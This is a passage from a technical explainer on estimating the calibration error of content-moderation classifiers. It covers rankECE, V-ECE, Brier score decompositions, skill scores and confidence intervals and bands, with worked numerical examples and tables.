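| 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.680 |
| 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | −0.085 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | |

The products add up to 0.55. Dividing by six gives 0.092, and the square root of that is a root-mean-square gap of 0.30. If the two harmful items had been the ones scored 0.65 and 0.85, the result would have been −0.025 instead of 0.092. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with these six scores, the standard error is about 0.075, so neither result is evidence of miscalibration.

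Many classifiers round their scores, which creates ties. Chatterjee and Barber handle ties by averaging the result over every possible order of the tied examples, and they give a formula that computes this average without listing the orders.

The average value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error. It falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total variation of the gap, or the sum of all its rises and falls as the score goes from 0 to 1. If the gap rises from 0 to 0.20 and returns to 0, V is 0.40, and the shortfall with 1,000 labels is at most 0.0014.

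A gap that changes sign very often causes trouble for rankECE, though less than for bins. In one of the paper's examples, the gap alternates between +0.20 and −0.20, so the true squared error is 0.04. With 100 full cycles, ten bins can show at most 0.004 of that error, even with unlimited data, while the average rankECE on 10,000 labels would be at least 0.032. With 10,000 cycles and only 1,000 labels, neighboring examples no longer reliably fall on the same side of the diagonal, and the average rankECE is at most 0.0002.

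The fine resolution of rankECE makes it noisy, because it behaves like a binned estimate with two examples per bin. Its standard error for a perfectly calibrated classifier is √(mean of p²(1 − p)² / n), which is 0.0058 for evenly spread scores and 1,000 labels. The debiased estimator with 15 bins has a standard error of about 0.0010 on the same data, so it is better unless the calibration curve zigzags within bins. In their experiments, Chatterjee and Barber compared rankECE only with uncorrected binned errors.

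### V-ECE

V-ECE starts from the idea that if scores are miscalibrated, some function of them should predict the labels better. It can estimate either the absolute or the squared calibration error. For the absolute error, the procedure is:

1. Split the labeled examples into five parts.
2. Using four parts, fit a recalibration function, which predicts the true rate from the score.
3. For each example in the fifth part, record Y − p if the function puts the true rate above the score p, and p − Y if it puts it below.
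4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, average everything, and replace a negative result with zero.

Suppose items scored 0.8 have a true harmful rate of 0.6, a gap of 0.20. If the fitted function puts the rate anywhere below 0.8, each harmless item contributes 0.8 and each harmful one −0.2, so the average contribution is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20, which equals the gap. The fitted rate only has to be on the correct side of 0.8, even if it is far from 0.6. If it is above 0.8, these items contribute −0.20 on average.

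Mistakes in the fitted function can therefore only lower the average estimate, whereas noise raises ECE. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the average before step 4's clipping is zero whatever function is fitted. The standard error is about √(v/n), or 0.012 with 1,000 labels and v = 0.15, while the null ECE with 15 bins is 0.038. Clipping adds an upward bias no larger than the standard error.

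For the squared error, V-ECE measures how much recalibration reduces the mean squared difference between score and label on the held-out part. Here the fitted function has to be close to the true curve, because any distance between them lowers the estimate.

To compare estimators against a known answer, Berta and colleagues took the scores of 176 real classifiers on 22 datasets. For each classifier, they fitted a calibration curve on separate data, treated it as the truth, and drew new labels from it three times. The test sets had about 950 to 9,600 examples. The second column below gives the estimators' total absolute error as a share of the total true calibration error.

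| Estimator | Total miss | Median estimate ÷ truth | Estimates above the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute: ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 34% | 1.33 | 88% |
| Absolute: ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 28% | 1.21 | 75% |
| Absolute: V-ECE | 22% | 0.84 | 27% |
| Squared: uncorrected, 15 equal-width bins | 77% | 2.54 | 94% |
| Squared: debiased, 15 equal-width bins | 25% | 0.97 | 45% |
| Squared: V-ECE | 25% | 0.48 | 16% |

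The main text of *V-ECE* reports that the new method is significantly more accurate than the debiased estimator on squared error, but the detailed results behind this table show no significant difference. The debiased estimator is also much simpler and has almost no bias. V-ECE has a clearer advantage over the binned versions on absolute error. Its default recalibration function combines 40 models, but a logistic regression with three parameters did as well and ran several hundred times faster.

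Using ordinary ECE to choose between classifiers worked better than using V-ECE. With 15 equal-width bins, ordinary ECE ranked the best calibrated of eight classifiers first in 59% of trials, against 32% for V-ECE. An upward bias doesn't change the classifiers' order if it affects all eight about equally.

Most of these classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, and they worked on tabular data, not text. None of the test sets was as small as a few hundred labels. On a set that small, the recalibration function will more often pick the wrong side, which lowers the estimate. A high V-ECE is good evidence of miscalibration, but a low one may only mean that the recalibration function fits poorly, which is a drawback for a team that wants to show its classifier is safe to deploy.

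### Why no estimator works for every classifier

All four methods need some assumption about the calibration curve to recover the true error. Chatterjee and Barber give a precise version of a known result showing that this is unavoidable. For any estimator, any number of labels, and any classifier whose scores cover some interval around a value c, there are populations for which the estimator's average misses the true squared error by c(1 − c)/2, or arbitrarily close to that. This gap is 0.125 at c = 0.5, and it doesn't shrink with more labels.

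The proof compares two populations. In the first, all scores are close to 0.5 and each item is harmful with a probability equal to its score, so the squared error is zero. The second population is a very long list of items drawn from the first, with each item's label drawn once and then fixed. Each score on the list belongs to a single item, so the true rate at that score is either 0 or 1. Every score is therefore off by about 0.5, and the squared error is about 0.25.

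A sample from the list looks like a sample from the first population unless it contains the same item twice. With 10,000 labels and a list of 10 billion items, the chance of that is at most 0.5%. Any estimator must then have nearly the same average for both populations. The right answers are 0 and 0.25, so that average will be off by about 0.125 or more for at least one of them. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the list can always be longer.

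If the classifier gives scores to many decimal places, hardly any two messages in a company's log have the same score, so the log resembles the second population. But a moderation team cares about the fraction of messages with similar scores that are harmful, which is about half in both populations.

Smoothness makes estimation possible because it rules out the second population. If the true rate changes by at most 2 for each unit of score, two examples whose scores differ by 0.001 have true rates within 0.002 of each other. The label of one therefore gives information about the other, so estimators can pool examples with nearby scores.

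Monotonicity instead limits the total movement of the curve. A curve that never falls can rise by at most 1. The score also rises by 1, so the gap between them has a total variation of at most 2. The bound for rankECE then limits the shortfall to 3/n, or 0.003 with 1,000 labels. A few exceptions to monotonicity do little harm, because a dip of 0.30 in the curve adds 0.60 to the total variation and only 0.0006 to the bound with 1,000 labels.

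A team can also avoid the problem by changing the classifier. The impossibility result holds only when scores cover an interval, not when a classifier has, say, 20 possible scores, each shared by many items. Kumar and colleagues propose a way to round scores with little loss of accuracy. They fit a smooth recalibration function, divide its outputs into equal-mass bins, and replace each output with the average output in its bin. The usual alternative, histogram binning, replaces each score with the observed share of positives in its bin, which is noisier because labels of 0 and 1 vary much more than fitted values do. On an image dataset with 1,000 labels for recalibration and 100 bins per class, the new method's calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's. The debiased estimator can then measure the error of the rounded scores without assuming a smooth curve, but the items within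 a bin lose their ranking.

### The cost of a guarantee without assumptions

Chatterjee and Barber do prove one guarantee that holds for every classifier and population. With probability at least 1 − δ, rankECE is within

√(81 ln(2/δ) / (32n))

of its own average value. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69, so the margin is √(9.34/n). A margin of 0.01 takes 9.34/0.0001, or about 93,400 labels. That is a margin on the squared scale, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a root-mean-square gap of 10 percentage points. With 1,000 labels the margin is 0.097, which corresponds to a gap of 31 points.

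Even this guarantee covers only the distance to rankECE's average, which may be below the true error. A guarantee about the true error still requires a limit on the total variation. The same kind of proof gives a weaker guarantee for the uncorrected binned squared error, which would need about 664,000 labels for a margin of 0.01.

The requirement is so large because the proof covers the worst case, in which replacing any one example could change the estimate by the maximum possible amount, 2.25/n. Real data are far less extreme. In the experiments on simulated data and online reviews, rankECE was close to the reference value even at moderate sample sizes. However, those results are averages over 100 repetitions, so they show that the bias is small but not how far off a single estimate tends to be.

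The standard errors given earlier are more useful for judging a single estimate. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores, they imply these numbers of labels for a 95% margin:

| Margin on the squared scale | Equivalent gap | Guarantee for any classifier | rankECE, typical | Debiased, 15 bins, typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 93,400 | 1,280 | 200 |
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1,490,000 | 20,500 | 780 |

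Real miscalibration adds some noise. If every score were off by 0.05, the number of labels needed would rise from 780 to about 1,450. The debiased figures also depend on the gap keeping roughly the same size and sign within each bin, and 780 labels are too few to check that in any detail.

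## The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a classifier's scores and the labels, with harmful coded as 1 and harmless as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. A harmful message scored 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a harmless one scored 0.9 adds 0.81. Because the formula compares each score with its own label, it needs no bins, and its result is correct on average at any sample size. But the Brier score combines calibration with how well the classifier separates harmful messages from harmless ones and how common harm is. Meteorologists have long split it into three parts to measure each separately.

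### Deriving the three parts

Suppose a classifier gives only a few different scores. Among the n_b messages with score s_b, a share o_b is harmful. Each harmful message has a squared difference of (1 − s_b)² and each harmless one has s_b², so the group's mean is

o_b(1 − s_b)² + (1 − o_b)s_b² = (s_b − o_b)² + o_b(1 − o_b)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second is the variance of the labels within the group, which remains even if the score is exactly right. The variance of all the labels is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the overall share of harmful messages. It equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them, so the average within-group variance is ō(1 − ō) minus the between-group variance. Averaging over all groups gives

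Brier score = Σ (n_b/N)(s_b − o_b)² − Σ (n_b/N)(o_b − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The three parts of the Brier score are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so a lower value is better, despite the name.

This example uses the twenty labeled messages from earlier, with each score replaced by the mean score of its bin. The overall share of harmful messages is 0.35.

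| Score | Messages | Harmful | Observed share | Squared gap from score | Squared distance from 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.0225 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| 0.84 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.0576 | 0.0625 |
| Weighted average | | | | 0.0219 | 0.0275 |

Reliability is 0.0219, resolution is 0.0275 and uncertainty is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. The Brier score should therefore be 0.0219 − 0.0275 + 0.2275 = 0.2219. Calculating the score directly gives the same result. The squared differences in the three groups add up to 1.700, 1.250 and 1.488, and their total of 4.438 divided by 20 is 0.2219.

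### What each part tells a moderation team

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert shows that the three parts can be computed from the Brier scores of three forecasts. The first forecast uses the classifier's own scores, the second replaces each score with the observed share of harmful items at that score, and the third gives every item the base rate. In the example, their Brier scores are 0.2219, 0.2000 and 0.2275. Reliability is the first minus the second, which is how much recalibration would lower the Brier score on these labels. Resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third.

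If the reliability term is high, a team can lower it by remapping the scores. Recalibration can't improve resolution, as Zhu and Ebert point out about weather forecasts. If resolution is low, the team needs a better classifier or more information, such as the rest of the conversation. Uncertainty depends only on the traffic, so no change to the classifier affects it.

The three classifiers from the earlier comparison of ranking and accuracy show why the total Brier score isn't enough. A gave all 100 messages a score of 0.2. B gave harmful messages 0.6 and harmless ones 0.4, and C gave harmful messages 0.3 and harmless ones 0.2.

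| Classifier | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

A and B have the same Brier score, even though A is perfectly calibrated but useless and B separates the classes perfectly. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the split to every strictly proper score, meaning any score whose expected value is best only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, says that clinical researchers often mistake a low Brier score for a sign of good calibration.

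Two perfectly calibrated classifiers with the same resolution may not be equally useful. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) gives an example with a base rate of 50%. One system scores a sixth of cases 0, a sixth 1 and the rest 0.5. The other scores half of cases 0.21 and half 0.79. Both have a resolution of 1/12. Suppose acting on a case gains 1 − t if the case is positive and loses t if it isn't, so that acting is worthwhile when the score is above t. At a threshold of 0.25, the first system gains more per case on average, 0.292 against 0.269. At 0.5, the second gains more, 0.144 against 0.083. A moderation team that knows its threshold should therefore look at performance at that threshold as well as at resolution.

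### Why the total needs no bins but the parts do

If no two messages have the same score, each message forms its own group, and the observed share in every group is 0 or 1. Reliability then equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, so the split is useless. A team therefore has to put similar scores into bins, but the three parts then describe the rounded scores instead of the real ones.

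The sum of the three binned parts can differ a lot from the Brier score of the original scores. For the twenty messages, the sum is 0.222 and depends only on how many were harmful in each bin. The Brier score of the original scores is 0.174 if the harmful messages had the highest scores in their bins, and 0.274 if they had the lowest.

Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, identify the two missing terms. One is the variance of the scores within bins, which raises the total. The other is twice the covariance between scores and labels within bins, which lowers the total when higher-scoring messages in a bin are more often harmful. They tested the split on 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with a single bin the three parts added up to about 0.25, because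 resolution is always zero when there is only one bin.

Stephenson and colleagues add both terms to resolution, which makes it less sensitive to the number of bins. Siegert, who computes the parts as score differences, includes them in reliability instead. For the twenty messages with the harmful ones at the top of each bin, including the terms in resolution raises it from 0.028 to 0.075, while including them in reliability lowers it from 0.022 to −0.026. A negative reliability means that replacing the scores with bin averages would give worse predictions. In that case, Siegert leaves the scores unchanged and reports a reliability of zero. Two teams with the same data could report quite different values for the parts, so they need to state the bins and the convention they used.

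Another split, which the psychologist Frank Yates proposed in 1982, needs only means, variances and a covariance. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, rewrites it as

Brier score = (σ_p − σ_y)² + 2σ_pσ_y(1 − ρ) + (mean score − base rate)²

where σ_p and σ_y are the standard deviations of scores and labels and ρ is their correlation. For classifier B, the terms are 0.102, 0 and 0.058. B's scores are perfectly correlated with the labels, but they vary too little and are too high on average. The last term checks whether the average score matches the base rate, but the first doesn't isolate miscalibration. For classifier A it is 0.16, even though A is perfectly calibrated. A team that wants to measure errors along the whole calibration curve still has to group or smooth the scores.

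### The bias of each part

Like any uncorrected squared calibration error, the plain reliability estimate reads too high. If q_b is the true share of harmful messages in bin b, the estimate exceeds the true binned value on average by

Σ q_b(1 − q_b) / N

With 15 bins, an average q(1 − q) of 0.15 and 500 labels, the excess is 15 × 0.15/500, or 0.0045. A real gap of 5 percentage points in every bin contributes only 0.0025.

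The same noise spreads out the observed shares, which raises resolution. The observed base rate also moves toward them by chance, which lowers resolution by ō(1 − ō)/N, using the true base rate for ō. Uncertainty is too low by the same amount. For a classifier with a 5-point gap everywhere and a base rate of 50%, the averages are:

| Part | True value | Average estimate, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
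| Reliability | 0.0025 | 0.0070 |
| Resolution | 0.1000 | 0.1040 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2500 | 0.2495 |
| Brier score of binned scores | 0.1525 | 0.1525 |

The biases cancel in the total. Resolution can also be too low. If a classifier had two bins, one with only harmful messages and one with only harmless ones, the share of harmful messages in each bin would have no noise, and only the downward bias would remain. Ferro and Fricker (2012) find the same pattern in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, with reliability too high, uncertainty too low, and resolution off in either direction.

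A team that trusts the plain estimates will overestimate how much recalibration can help. In the table, subtracting estimated reliability from the total suggests that recalibration would lower the Brier score to 0.1455, but the best achievable score with these bins is 0.1500, so the estimated gain is nearly three times the real one. Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) analyzes this overestimation and recommends better estimators. Roelofs and colleagues trace the debiased calibration error used in machine learning to Bröcker's work and to Ferro and Fricker's.

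The corrected reliability is the debiased squared error from earlier, which subtracts an estimate of the noise, X. Correcting the other two parts takes a second quantity, Y:

X = Σ (n_b/N) × o_b(1 − o_b)/(n_b − 1) and Y = ō(1 − ō)/(N − 1)

Both use observed shares. The corrected resolution is the plain value minus X plus Y, and the corrected uncertainty is the plain value plus Y. The Brier score doesn't change. For the twenty messages, X is 0.0389 and Y is 0.0120, so resolution falls from 0.0275 to 0.0006. The labels therefore provide no good evidence that the classifier's three score levels separate harmful from harmless messages.

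Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can be completely unbiased, though theirs has smaller biases than the standard one. One reason is that a bin may receive only one labeled example, which is too few to estimate the variance within the bin. This hardly matters with 500 labels in 15 equal-mass bins, but it can matter with equal-width bins when few messages score high.

### How much the parts vary

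Siegert's *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) approximates the sampling variance of each part by propagation of uncertainty. Each part is a function of counts, such as the number of harmful messages in each bin. The method calculates how much a part changes when each count changes slightly, then combines these sensitivities with the variances and covariances of the counts.

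If bin sizes are fixed and the true gap in a bin is d, a small change in the observed share changes the squared gap by about 2d times as much. When every bin has the same gap, the variance of the estimated reliability is about 4d²v/N, where v is the average of q(1 − q). This formula ignores the squared noise, so it gives zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier, even though its estimates still vary. The squared noise adds about 2Bv²/N² for B equal-mass bins. With 15 bins, v = 0.15 and a gap of 0.05, the standard error is 0.0024 at 500 labels, about as large as the true reliability of 0.0025, and 0.0006 at 5,000 labels. So 500 labels are too few to measure a 5-point gap, even after the bias is removed.

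In Siegert's simulation with 250 forecasts, correcting the bias increased the variance because the correction is itself estimated from the noisy labels, though he cautions that this is not a general result. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated and half the messages in a bin are truly harmful, a chance deviation in either direction makes o_b(1 − o_b) smaller, so the correction subtracts least when chance has made the squared gap largest. This raises the standard error of the bin's squared gap by 25% with 5 labels in the bin, but only by 3% with 33. For calibrated scores below about 0.15 or above about 0.85, the correction slightly reduces the variance instead. At a low score, for example, a few extra harmful messages raise both the squared gap and the amount subtracted, which partly offset each other.

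The total Brier score has no bias, but it is not very sensitive to miscalibration. Hoessly notes that predicting a probability 0.1 too high raises the expected score by only 0.01. In one simulated medical setting with 300 patients, perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.054, and 95% of the results fell between 0.037 and 0.074. Adding 0.1 to every prediction moved the median to 0.064 and the range to 0.050 to 0.080, so a single score of 0.06 would be consistent with either set of predictions.

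Comparing two sets of scores on the same labels is much more sensitive than comparing results from separate test sets, because most of the noise is common to both sets of scores. The difference of 0.010 then has a standard error of about 0.003. A team can therefore detect an improvement from recalibration with far fewer labels, provided it didn't fit the recalibration on those same labels.

### Low base rates and the skill score

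If 1% of messages are harmful, a classifier that always outputs 0.01 gets a Brier score of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, and one that always outputs 0 gets 0.0100. On a test set where half the messages are harmful, the best constant output gets 0.25. A Brier score of 0.01 might therefore be excellent on the second dataset but worthless on the first, which is why Hoessly warns against comparing Brier scores across populations with different base rates.

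The earlier example with 10,000 messages, 180 of them harmful, shows that a small Brier score can be misleading. The classifier gave a score of 0.98 to 100 messages, 40 of which were harmful, and 0.02 to the other 9,900. Its Brier score of 0.0196 looks very good, but giving every message a score of 0.018 would result in a lower Brier score, 0.0177.

The Brier skill score makes this comparison explicit:

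skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the constant base rate) = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the constant forecast has a skill of 0, and any forecast worse than the constant has a negative skill. The classifier above has a skill of −0.11. Replacing its two scores with the observed shares, 0.40 and 0.014, would raise its skill to 0.08. The scores contain some information, but their miscalibration lowers the skill by more than that information raises it.

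A skill of 1 requires scores of exactly 0 and 1 that are always right, so a value well below 1 doesn't mean the classifier is poor. A perfectly calibrated classifier with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a Brier score of 0.167 and a skill of 0.33. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects to skill scores partly because even the best possible probabilities may have a skill far below 1.

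The skill score also depends on the reference forecast. Suppose a test set is half ordinary chat, where 1% of messages are harmful, and half messages that users have reported, where 30% are. A classifier that only checks which group a message came from and outputs that group's base rate has a skill of 0.16 against the pooled base rate of 15.5%, but zero skill within either group. Hamill and Juras, in *Measuring forecast skill*, describe the same problem in weather forecasting, where pooling places or seasons with different climates makes forecasts look more skillful than they are. Siegert recommends using whatever forecast would be available as a fallback as the reference, which here would be each group's base rate.

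Estimating skill from a sample also introduces bias, because skill is a ratio. In Wheatcroft's example, two forecasting systems are equally accurate and have normally distributed errors, but the estimated skill of one relative to the other averages −2/(N − 2) instead of zero. With 50 forecasts that is −0.04, which makes the reference system look better than it is. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two mean scores, which doesn't have this bias.

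With few harmful examples, neither version is precise. *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, 2008) found that establishing skill for infrequent events takes a few hundred forecasts. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 300 messages has a 5% chance of containing no harmful ones. The uncertainty term is then zero, so the skill score is undefined.

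A useful classifier may need many more labels. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 1% of messages a score of 0.5 and the rest about 0.005, again with a base rate of 1%. Half of all harmful messages are in the high-scoring group, and the skill is 0.24. On 1,000 random labels, its Brier score would be 0.0024 lower than the constant's on average, with a standard error of 0.0017. The expected difference reaches two standard errors only at about 2,000 labels, of which around 20 would be harmful.

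## Confidence intervals for calibration error and reliability diagrams

A confidence interval is a range of values that are reasonably compatible with the labels. If a team drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. The percentage that actually do is the method's coverage. Good coverage is easy to get for a single bin but harder for a whole reliability diagram or for the calibration error, where some common methods have coverage well below 95%.

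### One bin

The observed share of harmful messages in a bin is a proportion, so the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval applies to it. In the hand calculation of ECE, three of the five messages in the top bin were harmful. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the true rate at which three or more harmful messages out of five would turn up 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time. These limits are 0.15 and 0.95. The bin's mean score of 0.84 is between them, so these five labels are no evidence of miscalibration.

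For planning, a simpler formula based on the standard error is close enough. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so for a half-width of w, the bin needs

n_b = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

| True share in the bin | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 labels | 384 | 2,401 |
| 0.7 | 81 | 323 | 2,017 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 138 | 864 |

These counts are for one bin. With evenly spread scores and ten equal-mass bins, the middle bins need about 380 labels each for ±5 points, so a random sample would need about 3,800 in total.

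The simple formula is less reliable in small bins and when the proportion of harmful messages is near 0 or 1. If 90 of 100 messages are harmful, it gives an interval of 0.84 to 0.96, while the exact interval is 0.82 to 0.95. With only ten labels and a true rate of 0.9, there is a 35% chance that all ten messages are harmful. The exact interval would then run from 0.69 to 1, but the simple formula gives an interval of zero width at 1.0. So does the bootstrap, which resamples the existing labels with replacement and measures how much the results vary. Both methods' intervals therefore contain the true rate at most 65% of the time in this case. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding pseudo-counts (imaginary extra results) to the bootstrap for small samples with high proportions.

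The moderation team that reviews every message scored above 0.7 needs only one bin. Suppose the flagged messages have a mean score of 0.85, and 150 of 200 labeled ones are harmful. The exact 95% confidence interval for the harmful fraction is about 0.68 to 0.81. The mean score is above this interval, so the scores are too high on average.

An interval for the bin's average doesn't test the individual scores in it. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) tests each score against the labels in its bin and reports the percentage of scores that differ significantly from the observed share. This measure depends heavily on bin width. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has scores spread evenly from 0.7 to 0.9 in one bin, and 80% of the messages in it are harmful. With 100 labels, the exact interval is 0.71 to 0.87, and about 17% of the scores fall outside it. With 1,000 labels, the interval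 is 0.77 to 0.82, and about 75% fall outside. Matsubara and colleagues choose bins with an algorithm that brings the scores in each bin closer to its observed share, within limits on bin size.

### Ten intervals at once

If each bin in a ten-bin reliability diagram has its own 95% confidence interval, the chance that all ten intervals contain their bins' true rates is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A perfectly calibrated classifier would therefore appear miscalibrated in at least one bin about 40% of the time. With 15 bins, that rises to 54%.

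The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of intervals. For ten bins, each interval must have 99.5% coverage, so it extends 2.81 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. This roughly doubles the number of labels needed for the same width, from 138 to 284 at a rate of 0.9 and from 384 to 788 at 0.5. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) points out that the correction makes the intervals only slightly wider than necessary when the bins contain different examples, because the errors in different bins are then independent.

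A smooth curve through the data has the same problem, and it can look more certain than separate bins do. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, illustrate this with a model that predicts whether adults admitted to hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. They generated the outcomes from the model's own probabilities, so the model was perfectly calibrated.

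The 100 calibration curves still varied widely. At a predicted probability of 0.9, the observed probability ranged from about 0.6 to 1. For predictions between 0 and 0.05, it ranged from about 0 to 0.3. Someone who ran only one of these studies could easily have concluded that the model greatly overestimated high risks, or that it greatly underestimated the risk for patients with low predictions.

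### Calibration bands

A calibration band contains the true calibration curve at every score simultaneously, with 95% confidence. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, construct one without choosing bins. They assume only that the true rate never falls as the score rises.

Their method sorts the examples by score and considers every run of neighboring examples. Suppose one run contains 100 messages with scores from 0.70 to 0.80, and 60 of them are harmful. Taken alone, this run has an exact interval of 0.50 to 0.70. Because the curve never falls, the rate at a score of 0.70 can't be higher than the run's average rate, so the interval's upper limit applies to all scores of 0.70 or lower. Likewise, its lower limit applies to all scores of 0.80 or higher. The band at each score uses the tightest upper and lower limits from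 all the runs.

With N different scores there are N(N + 1)/2 runs, each with two limits. To keep the total error rate at 5%, the method sets each limit's error rate to 0.05/(N² + N). For 1,000 different scores, that is about 1 in 20 million, which puts each limit about 5.3 standard errors from the observed share. Rounding scores to three decimals keeps the number of runs manageable when the test set is larger.

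The guarantee holds at any sample size as long as the curve never falls. In simulations with 512 to 32,768 examples, Dimitriadis and colleagues found coverage above 99.8% for every such curve they tried, against a target of 95%. The band is therefore wider than necessary, because the correction treats hundreds of thousands of overlapping runs as if their errors never coincided. An older type of band, which assumes a particular formula for the curve, rarely reached its stated coverage in the same simulations.

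They say that the band needs at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow. Its approximate half-width at a score of 0.5 follows from the construction, for a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores:

| Labels | Half-width of the band at 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.29 |
| 5,000 | 0.17 |
| 30,000 | 0.09 |
| 200,000 | 0.05 |

Even at 5,000 labels, the band at 0.5 spans about 0.33 to 0.67. It narrows slowly as labels are added because longer runs, like wider bins, have less noise but mix scores with different true rates. The band is narrower where the true rate is close to 0 or 1 and shrinks faster where the curve is flat.

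### A million births

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied their band to models that predict whether a baby will weigh less than 2,500 grams at birth. They used records of 3.86 million US births in 2017, in which 8.1% of the babies were below that weight, and kept 1,000,000 births for testing. They ran the Hosmer-Lemeshow test on three models. This test, a standard check in medicine, groups predictions into bins and compares observed with expected counts. It rejected perfect calibration for all three models, with p-values of essentially zero.

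The first model's band contained the diagonal at every score. At a predicted risk of 5%, the band for the true risk ran from 4.6% to 6.7%. The bands showed that the second model, which treated the week of gestation as a continuous variable, was miscalibrated at very low predictions and above 20%. The third was miscalibrated below 10%, where most of the predictions that matter to doctors are.

The first model is probably not perfectly calibrated, as the Hosmer-Lemeshow test indicated. With 100,000 births in a bin and a true rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.07 percentage points, so a gap of 0.2 points is almost three standard errors. The band is less sensitive to such small gaps, but it gives an upper bound on their size, which a p-value doesn't.

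Like the monotonic sweep, the band can fail if the curve has a dip. A large enough sample can reveal the dip, because the band's lower limit then rises above its upper limit. This happened with the second birth-weight model for predictions between 0.1% and 2.7%. But a smaller sample often won't reveal it. In one simulation, the true rate fell from 0.64 to 0.36 over the middle of the score range. Checking for this crossing detected the dip 14% of the time with 1,024 examples and 81% with 2,048. When the rate fell from 0.54 to 0.46, the check detected the dip 16% of the time with 16,384 examples and 89% with 32,768.

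### An interval for the calibration error

An interval for the calibration error is harder to construct than one for a proportion, because the error can't be negative and its estimate behaves differently when the true error is zero. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, use the squared error. Their estimator takes the residuals (label minus score) in each bin and multiplies each one by every other residual in that bin:

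estimate = (1/n) × Σ over bins of [1/(n_b − 1)] × Σ r_i r_j, for i ≠ j

Multiplying residuals from different examples removes the bias, as in rankECE.

To see why zero is special, suppose a bin has a true gap d and a chance deviation e. The observed squared gap is

(d + e)² = d² + 2de + e²

The correction removes the average of e² but leaves its random variation. The deviation e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If d isn't zero, the term 2de dominates in a large sample, so the estimate's error also shrinks as 1/√n. If d is zero, that term disappears, and the remaining error shrinks as 1/n. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many labels for a miscalibrated classifier but only twice as many for a calibrated one. An interval derived for one case can have the wrong width in the other.

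Sun and colleagues prove that with enough data and enough bins, the estimate is approximately normal in both cases, with different standard errors. Their procedure is:

1. Compute the estimate and replace a negative value with zero.
2. Form the usual interval for a miscalibrated classifier.
3. If its lower limit is less than half the estimate, use an adjusted lower limit that can't be negative.
4. Decide separately whether to include zero itself, by checking whether the estimate is small enough to have come from a calibrated classifier.
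5. Take square roots to get an interval for the root-mean-square gap.

With the separate check, the 90% interval for one image classifier included every calibration error above 0% up to 2.86%, but not 0% itself. The data were evidence against perfect calibration but did not rule out an arbitrarily small error.

For a two-class classifier's confidence and bins 0.05 wide, the interval from the step 4 formula includes zero whenever the estimated root-mean-square gap is below about 0.10 with 100 labels, or 0.03 with 1,000. These cutoffs assume that every bin contains plenty of examples. If many bins are nearly empty, the cutoffs are too high and the interval will include zero too often.

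The width of the interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If the estimated calibration gap is 5 points and confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the 90% interval would be roughly 2 to 7 points with 1,000 labels and 4 to 6 points with 5,000.

### Why the bootstrap gives intervals that are too high

The popular bootstrap method can place error bars for calibration error too high, because it treats chance gaps between predicted and observed rates as real and then adds a second round of noise by resampling. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with 1,000 labels, 15 equal-mass bins and an average p(1 − p) of 0.15, the ECE averages 0.038 on the original data and about 0.054 on the resampled data. An interval that covers the middle 95% of the resampled values would almost never contain the true error of zero.

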